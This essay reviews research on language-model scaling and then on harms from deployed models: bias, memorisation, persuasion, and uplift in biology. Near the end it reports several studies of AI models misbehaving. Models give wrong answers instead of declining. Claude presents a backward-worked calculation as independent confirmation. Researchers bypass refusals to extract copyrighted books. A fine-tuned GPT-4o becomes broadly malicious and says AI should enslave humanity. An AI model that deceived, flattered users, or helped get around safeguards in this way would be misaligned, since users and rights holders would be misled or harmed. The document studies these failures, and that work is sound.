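The Chinchilla formula is a good guide to dividing a training budget between model size and text, but a much weaker guide to where the loss levels off. Its original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods, while the corrected constants give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were also ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the best ratio stayed near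 20 under every interpretation.

*Skaling* (2026) tested the formula on a newer collection of training runs. The formula fit almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.995, but its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. Until recently, no theory could predict the exponents for a modern language model. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derived the data exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context helps to predict the next token. The predictions matched results from small models trained on two collections of text. Such a theory gives a reason to expect the curve to continue, but nobody has yet tested it at the scale of a commercial model.

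### Sudden abilities

A model's average loss can barely change while one of its skills improves greatly. If one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only ln 9 / 1,000, or about 0.002.

Loss also doesn't measure which token the model ranks first. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that this ranking decides the answer when a model always picks its most probable token. One model might give the correct token a probability of 40% and a wrong token 50%, while another gives the correct token 30% and every other token less. The first model has a lower loss on the correct token, but only the second picks it.

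Kaplan and colleagues found that varying a network's depth and width within a wide range had little effect on its loss. But in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with long series of rearrangements, adding layers helped far more than adding width. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in how many dependent steps they can take in one pass.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and writing out a chain of thought did not help models until they had roughly 100 billion. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning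 in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a larger model with a similar design, later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score can jump even if the underlying probability improves smoothly. For example, if an addition problem has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right half the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per digit the figure is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. Steady progress on individual digits therefore shows up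 as almost no progress and then a leap on a test that counts only complete answers.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks, their models' loss improved at sizes where accuracy was still no better than chance. But they noted that performance also jumps as models grow on multiple-choice tests, where partial credit is not an issue.

Later work partly supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice tests by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and performance still began to rise only after the pre-training loss fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeated the same training with different random starting points, and the results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. If 10% of small models and 80% of large ones end up in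 the successful cluster, a researcher who trains one of each will probably see a sudden jump, even though the chance of success may have risen gradually.

A minimum number of layers can also produce a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers for the task's difficulty, however the answers are scored. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still cannot tell which ones reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. The smooth measures that critics point to help with forecasting only if someone has chosen one in advance and knows what value of it makes the skill useful.

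### Larger models and longer reasoning that do worse

Some abilities decline with scale. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) reports on a public contest that offered prizes for finding tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest produced 11 data sets, and the paper gives four likely causes of the decline. Larger models may repeat a memorised text when the prompt asks for something slightly different. They may imitate undesirable patterns in their training data, or solve an easy task that resembles the harder one in the question. They may draw the wrong lesson from correct examples. If every example in a prompt describes a wise bet that won or a foolish bet that lost, a model may learn to call any winning bet wise.

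*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models and found that performance recovered on six of the 11 tasks. With one solved example in the prompt, performance no longer declined steadily on any of the tasks.

Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some problems in ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 such problems, making up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. Choosing the problems after seeing the scores exaggerates the gap, because the larger models will have done badly on some of them by chance. But the pattern appeared in four model families, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

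Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on simple counting questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but the prompt also contained up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or code snippets. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% when it reasoned for longer on prompts with irrelevant mathematics. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

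The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one set-up they asked for more or less reasoning. In the other they let each model answer a question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. When there were five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer in the second set-up, but showed no such decline when the researchers controlled the length. A model that is already confused may write more, so a long wrong answer does not show that the length caused the mistake. On logic puzzles, o3-mini also improved when it received a larger reasoning budget, although its longer answers were worse than its shorter ones. The results for Claude Opus 4 are better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because its accuracy fell in both set-ups.

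Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose the weakness. They found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, and very little on the contest's tasks for larger models. Extra size and extra reasoning therefore seem to cause failures for different reasons. These failures are consistent with the general finding that both usually help.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

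Reinforcement learning for reasoning scales differently from pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that a power law described the results less reliably than an S-shaped curve. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the pre-training formula, the curve is:

r = r₀ + (M − r₀) / (1 + (K/C)^s)

Here r is the share of attempts that succeed, C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, r₀ is the success rate at the start and M is the ceiling. K is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 hours on one processor, with s equal to 1. It will score 40% at that point, 56% after 100,000 hours and just under 60% after a million, so the last 900,000 hours add about three points.

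A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so any such curve must eventually flatten. A ceiling well below 100% is informative because it means more of the same training won't solve the remaining problems. A better method or a better starting model may raise the ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, says the study used over 400,000 processor-hours and found that increasing model size helped most. A much larger model overtook one with eight billion parameters after only a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Scaling pre-training and scaling reinforcement learning therefore depend on each other, and a limit on pre-training can lower the ceiling that reinforcement learning reaches.

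The curve describes improvement on new problems similar to those in training, but it does not predict how far that improvement will carry over to other work. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen and one Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematical problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

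### Whether training adds abilities or makes them reliable

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to find solutions it could already produce. They test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

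1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 28% with 16 attempts, 73% with 64 and 99.4% with 256.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. An original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version on Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, when each had 128 attempts.

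A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the original model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. On average, it solves two of them on the first attempt and 99 within 256 attempts. After training, it solves 70 of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 30. Its first-attempt score has risen from 2% to 63%, but its pass@256 has fallen from 99% to 70%. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model favor some of the solutions it could already produce and lose others.

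The original models might have guessed. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random 1,024 times has a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. The original model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it answered, and for five of the six clear cases among the examination problems. These checks make pure guessing unlikely, but they cover few difficult problems.

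In response, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure that requires both the reasoning and the final answer to be correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, with some checks by hand. The judge had only eight billion parameters and had learned from a reasoning model, so it may have been biased toward solutions in the trained model's style.

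Another reason ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with the hardest problems is mechanical. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training makes each attempt more or less likely depending on whether its reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a 2% success rate and 16 attempts, every attempt fails 72% of the time.

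Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to increase the reasoning capacity of five small models. They used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of each model's ability, gave the model a stronger model's written solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. They did this three times for each model. The average share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by 9.8 percentage points above the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues, who also found that learning from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning. The method may not be available to a company that already has the strongest model, because it requires solutions from a stronger one.

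Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without a teacher can widen the range of problems a model solves on some tasks. Training on mathematics usually lowered pass@1024 on mathematical tests. On BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new, since a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

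The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one matters less for long problems. If training raises the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99%, a model completes a 100-step solution in 37% of attempts instead of about one in 38,000. The training adds no new kind of step, but it lets the model solve a problem that the original model would almost certainly fail to solve in 256 attempts. The published experiments also used models with at most 32 billion parameters and relatively little training, so they cannot show what reinforcement learning does in the largest commercial models.

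Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is correct, so it overstates what a user can rely on. A user benefits from one correct answer in 256 only if they can recognise it. Automated tests can check computer code, but no comparable check exists for most legal advice. Choosing the most common answer does not help either if the correct one appears only 2% of the time.

### Data, electricity and the cost of each answer

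The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The rise shows that the methods used to improve models still work in combination, but not how much each contributed. Because the rate is per year rather than per unit of computation, it can stay steady even if each additional point requires more computation.

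The supply of text limits pre-training most directly. By the 20-to-1 rule, a model with seven trillion parameters needs 140 trillion tokens. If a developer has only 14 trillion, the corrected formula predicts that enlarging the model from 700 billion parameters to seven trillion will lower the loss by 0.02, instead of the 0.04 predicted with the full 140 trillion. With 14 trillion tokens, no model would get below a loss of 1.85. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains why companies may use more text than the rule suggests: the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. The formula assumes text of constant quality, so better or artificially generated text could change these figures in either direction.

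Another tenfold increase in both model size and training data would take a hundred times the computation and, with the same hardware and methods, a hundred times the energy. If the original training run drew 10 megawatts for three months, the larger one would need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, to finish in the same time. Even with hardware five times as efficient, it would need 200 megawatts.

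Test-time compute moves the cost from training to use. A company pays for pre-training once, however many people use the model, but it pays for a long chain of thought every time someone asks a question. If a model needs 50 times as many tokens to solve a harder problem, a customer with a million such problems pays for the extra tokens on each one. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, and Epoch disagree about how serious a burden this is. The burden depends on whether the price of a given level of performance falls faster than the number of tokens needed for the next level rises. Better chips and smaller models that learn from larger ones push the price down. If companies spend all those savings on longer reasoning, the best available answers can stay expensive even as the price of matching last year's best falls.

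### Extending the curves to general intelligence

No loss value or score on Epoch's index marks the arrival of AGI, so a forecast that the loss will reach 1.85 does not by itself predict how well a model will reason or do professional work. Trends on particular tasks have also been misleading. Extrapolating from GPT-3's results on Word in Context would have wrongly suggested that larger models would keep failing, and extrapolating from the inverse-scaling results would have wrongly suggested that performance on six tasks would keep getting worse.

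Some definitions of AGI concern how much data a system needs to learn, which the loss curve does not track. Joscha Bach, for example, wants a machine that learns from much less material than people do. Larger models do learn more from each token, as Kaplan and colleagues reported, but the corrected formula limits this gain. A model ten times Chinchilla's size would need about 390 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, and even an infinitely large one would need about 190 billion. A child learns to speak from less than one billion words. The comparison is rough, because children also see, touch and talk to people, but it suggests that increasing size alone would not let models learn from as few words as children do.

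Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* makes a similar comparison with driving. Its author needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving test, while Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles. The article nevertheless finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. Critics of scaling, including LeCun, mostly argue from what they think intelligence requires, and existing scaling curves cannot refute that argument.

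Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* defends extrapolating AI progress even if LeCun is right that scaling language models is not sufficient for AGI. The essay argues that companies keep a stock of alternative methods and would turn to them within months if language models stopped improving, so progress would resume from about where it had stopped. It also estimates how long another idea as important as the transformer might take, using a common rule of thumb based only on the nine years since the last one. The rule gives an even chance of another within nine years and a 25% chance within three, but the estimate assumes that one more idea would be enough. At most, the argument supports a forecast of when AGI might arrive by some method. It doesn't support the claim that scaling language models is sufficient, since it is designed to hold even if that claim is false.

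## Tests of bias, leakage, persuasion and misuse

The ethical risks of large pre-trained models have three causes, and scaling should affect each differently. Some harm comes from errors, such as an invented safe dose for a medicine, and a more capable model should make fewer errors. Training data can cause harm even if a model gets every fact right, because the model may absorb a prejudice or store a private letter, and a larger network has room for more of both. Capability itself creates risks that grow as models improve, because a model that argues well is useful to a swindler and one that understands laboratory work may help someone make a weapon.

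Even the harm from errors may not fall when the error rate does. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and its users check half its answers, so 5% of the answers are undetected errors. Its successor is wrong only 2% of the time, but people trust it more and check only one answer in twenty, so 1.9% are undetected errors. If they also ask it ten times as many questions, undetected errors rise from 50 in 1,000 answers to 190 in 10,000.

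### Answering instead of declining

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, solve anagrams, answer questions about cities and about science, and do practical jobs such as reformatting a list. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (declining the question or failing to address it).

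Larger and more heavily post-trained models gave more correct answers, but also more wrong ones, because they almost never avoided questions. Suppose an older model gets 20 questions out of 100 right, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. Wrong answers make up 25% of the older model's failures and 88% of the newer one's. Zhou and colleagues use this share to measure how readily a model answers questions it can't get right. The measure makes progress look worse than it is, since the newer model's answers are wrong less often (37% of the time instead of 50%).

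The researchers could separate the effect of post-training from that of size because several LLaMA and BLOOM models exist both with and without it. Among the models without post-training, larger ones gave considerably more wrong answers. Post-training made models avoid answering much less often and further increased the number of wrong answers.

No model had a range of easy questions on which it was reliable across the tasks, so users could not avoid errors by keeping to them. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty. In a separate experiment, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. They were reliable only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which take little effort to check.

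The study's main weakness is its broad definition of avoidance. Unrelated text from an early model counted as avoidance, although it was not a sign of caution. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that post-trained models more often decline for a good reason, explaining that they don't know. The study also left out reasoning models and models with tools. The researchers later published dozens of examples of similar faults in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but they call these anecdotal, and hand-picked examples can't be used to estimate an error rate.

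Newer tests find the same problem in some models but not others. *AbstentionBench* (2025) used 20 data sets that include questions with false assumptions, missing information or no agreed answer. Larger models were no better at declining such questions, and training for reasoning made models worse at declining them but more accurate elsewhere. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that common scoring rules reward guessing.

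*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of its questions correctly, the highest score at the time, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively. These rates must be shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, since a model with 39% accuracy can get at most 61% of all the questions wrong. On that reading, Grok 4 gave false answers to about 39% of all the questions and GPT-5 to about 49%, despite their equal accuracy.

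The difference is even larger between two much smaller models tested in *KGHaluBench* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8% of the people and things they were asked about, but Llama hallucinated in 30% of cases and Gemma in 59%, because Llama declined more often. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions. So the shift from declining to guessing that Zhou and colleagues observed is not inevitable as models improve, and a model's training seems to matter more than its size.

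*PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models on concepts that do not exist. The models invented an explanation 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Overall, Gemma 3 hallucinated in 73.3% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. The models that most often declined to explain imaginary concepts also tended to decline more often when the concept was real.

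Some failures are less dangerous because they are obvious to the user. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each as tools for automating the assessment of medical students. Several made no mistakes in the runs they finished but failed to finish at least one run. An examiner would notice a missing set of marks, but might not notice a wrong mark with a plausible explanation.

### Agreeing with the user

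A model can also give a wrong answer because someone in the conversation seems to want it, a tendency known as sycophancy. Post-training may encourage this. If the people who rank answers prefer those that agree with them, the reward model will learn to give higher scores for agreement as well as for accuracy.

Young's experiment with planted hints also measures how easily models are swayed by hints. Attributing a wrong option to a professor changed 34% of answers, attributing it to the model itself changed 11%, and just moving it to first place changed 3%.

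Some of this deference is sensible, since someone who is unsure of an answer has good reason to give weight to a professor's opinion. A test in which the professor is always wrong penalizes sensible deference as well as flattery. A fairer test would also include correct hints and measure whether the model follows them more often than wrong ones. Claude's false calculation of a cosine is harder to excuse, because the model worked backwards from the user's suggested answer and presented the result as independent confirmation.

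Moral judgments usually have no answer key, but they should at least stay the same when someone rewords the facts. Zhou and colleagues found that post-trained models are in general less sensitive to wording than their predecessors, though they did not test moral questions. Models are still sensitive to a change of dialect, which is more troubling.

### Prejudice triggered by dialect

People who would never express a racist opinion may still think less of someone because of how they speak. Linguists study this with the matched guise technique, in which listeners judge recordings of speakers of two languages or dialects. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the technique to language models. The researchers gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American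 English, without mentioning race. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They then compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as completions of sentences such as "a person who says this tends to be".

The models associated African American English with adjectives more negative than any that Americans had chosen for African Americans in studies since 1933. When the prompt named African Americans openly, most of the models described them more positively than people had in any of those studies. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants were already guilty of murder,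 the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

Larger models understood African American English better and showed less open prejudice, but more covert prejudice. Training with human feedback also reduced open prejudice, but had no clear effect on covert prejudice. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives that GPT-3 associated with African Americans averaged 0.22, while those of GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, averaged 1.05. The averages for African American English were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that chance could explain. An auditor who only asked the models about race would have seen the improvement but missed the remaining prejudice against the dialect.

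Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about open racism, so they filter it out and train against it, but take no similar steps against prejudice about dialect. The filters may make matters worse, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that they remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. It also cites evidence that reward models are about four percentage points less accurate on texts in the dialect and often score standard English higher.

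The conviction rates measure association and do not predict verdicts, because no court decides a case on a single tweet. The figures also combine comparisons between tweets with the same meaning and comparisons between unrelated tweets, so differences in subject matter may have contributed to the results. The evidence on model size is also weaker than it appears, because the sample sizes imply that the largest size class contained only one model.

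Later studies have repeated the main finding with newer models. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models with downloadable parameters on judgments about tenants, neighbours and flatmates. They took 260 tweets in African American English with equivalents in standard American English, added versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and scored every adjective with

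q = s(adjective | dialect) − s(adjective | standard American English)

where s is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, averaged over its tokens. If "messy" is a single token with a probability of 0.2% after the dialect and 0.1% after standard English, q is ln 2, or about 0.69. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin came off worst. Nigerian Standard English, the variety taught in schools and used in offices, did better than American English when the model was judging a tenant but worse as the relationship became closer. Both varieties are Nigerian, so the social prestige of a way of speaking seems to matter separately from the speaker's identity. But a language model produced the Nigerian sentences, with two native speakers checking them, and they may exaggerate the features that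 models associate with each variety.

The effect also depends on how a company uses the model. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The gap between the dialects was much larger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately. This matters for recruitment, which usually involves ranking candidates against each other. Naming the dialects in the prompt made the gap even larger, whereas in the earlier study the models were more favourable when race was explicit. The two results may be compatible, since naming a dialect differs from naming a group of people.

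Some of these ratings may reflect style rather than contempt, because a reader could call an informal tweet unsophisticated without thinking less of its writer. This explanation is less convincing for the ratings of intelligence and aggression, which also differed between the dialects. Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap on some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but not consistently when they compared tweets side by side. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce bias in the setting it targets and leave it in place elsewhere.

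### Books stored in the parameters

A network can store exact copies of parts of its training text. The standard test, associated with Carlini and colleagues, gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. They reported in 2022 that larger models reproduce more of their training text, and that models are more likely to reproduce passages they were trained on many times.

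Models can reproduce far more than fifty tokens, which is only a few sentences. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe earlier work in which a version of Llama 3.1 70B with no post-training to make it refuse reproduced entire books almost word for word from a short opening passage. In August and September 2025, they tried the same with four commercial products that do have safeguards. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked the model to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. They measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word.

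Researchers recovered 76.8% of the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, neither of which refused the request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers bypassed the refusals, Claude produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced 4% and stopped at the end of the first chapter. As with dialect prejudice, post-training had changed what the models would readily write but had not removed what they had learned.

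These results are the most striking and are not typical. The researchers mainly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, and most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered no more than 10%. They also used different settings for each product, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the companies. The percentages also do not measure how likely the models are to reveal private information. The text of a famous novel appears on the web in many copies and quotations, whereas a patient's letter to a doctor might appear once, and a model is much less likely to memorise text that appears only once in its training data. The experiment shows that refusals are a weak safeguard against the extraction of memorised text, which is a reason to keep private documents out of the training data.

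### The same mistakes in different models

Models from companies that train on much of the same text may also share the same faults. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that the models answered nearly all its questions correctly, but that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest ones. Many of the errors involved updating a probability after new evidence, or knowledge that had recently changed.

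If two models each get 5% of questions wrong independently, both will be wrong on only one question in 400, so a doctor can learn a lot by asking the second model. If they fail on the same 5%, asking the second model only adds false confidence. The study could not establish that shared training data caused the shared errors. Writers of multiple-choice questions deliberately make some wrong options tempting, so models trained on different data might also choose the same one.

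A model's errors do more harm when several institutions rely on it, as Bommasani and his colleagues warned. Suppose that five employers use screening programs that each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If the programs err independently, all five will reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If every employer uses the same model and it treats an application the same way each time, one in ten will be rejected by all five. Genetics exam questions do not measure how close real institutions are to either case. Scaling could still reduce the harm in both cases if it lowered the error rate, even without making the models more diverse.

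### Persuasion by volume

An accurate and unbiased model could still be dangerous if it were good enough at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or a model, without being told which, and rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

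The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

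| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement over the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. Participants could barely tell when a partner gave them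 false information.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a typed chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. However, canvassers usually speak to people, and they cannot use much of their skill in a typed chat with a stranger. The software also prevented them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. The comparison is therefore fair for text messages, but it does not show that AI would raise more than canvassers in person.

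The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. So a single conversation is unlikely to change someone's politics for long, but a campaign could time its messages for the week before an election, and many people talk to a chatbot every day.

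Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes. If AI's persuasive advantage comes from speed and volume, models may have had most of it for some time, and further scaling may improve persuasion less than an ability such as mathematics. Scaling could still make the claims themselves more convincing. It could also make them more accurate, but nothing in the results suggests that greater accuracy would make them more persuasive.

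### Novices in a biology laboratory

Models score well on written tests of biology, which has led to fears that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represent the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

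Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Participants with the models were also further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. By the end, people with the models thought the models were less helpful than they had at first, while people without them had become more convinced that the models would have helped.

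With so few successes, the main result is compatible with very different effects, from about a quarter of the success rate without models to 2.6 times that rate (95% confidence interval). Even if the models had doubled the rate, the expected result of about ten successes against five would not have been statistically significant. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

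The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on written tests did not turn novices into competent virologists in 2025. It is much less informative about current models, which are considerably more capable, or about people with laboratory training who need help with only one difficult step. The participants' main obstacles included a lack of manual and visual skills, which a better text model does not directly supply. They also included wrong sequences and materials, and scaling might remove those errors. A model that became more reliable for legitimate researchers would also become more useful to people who intend harm.

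### Narrow training with broad effects

A model that generalises well can also cause harm nobody intended if it generalises the wrong lesson from its training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several thousand programming requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humanity. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for teaching purposes, so the model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the code as well as how to write it.

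This effect is called emergent misalignment, and some questions produce far more bad answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a network's activations on a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted activations in similar directions on the training and evaluation prompts, which may help explain how narrow training affects behaviour on other tasks. Changing the training schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

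The usual demonstrations are artificial, since few companies would deliberately train a model on thousands of sabotaged programs, and researchers selected the questions with the highest rates. A criminal who wanted a malicious model could also train one directly. The more realistic danger is that a company fine-tunes a model on its own flawed data and then tests it only on the job it was trained for. The model would do that job as intended, so the company would have no reason to test it on anything else.

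## Harms and incidents observed in use

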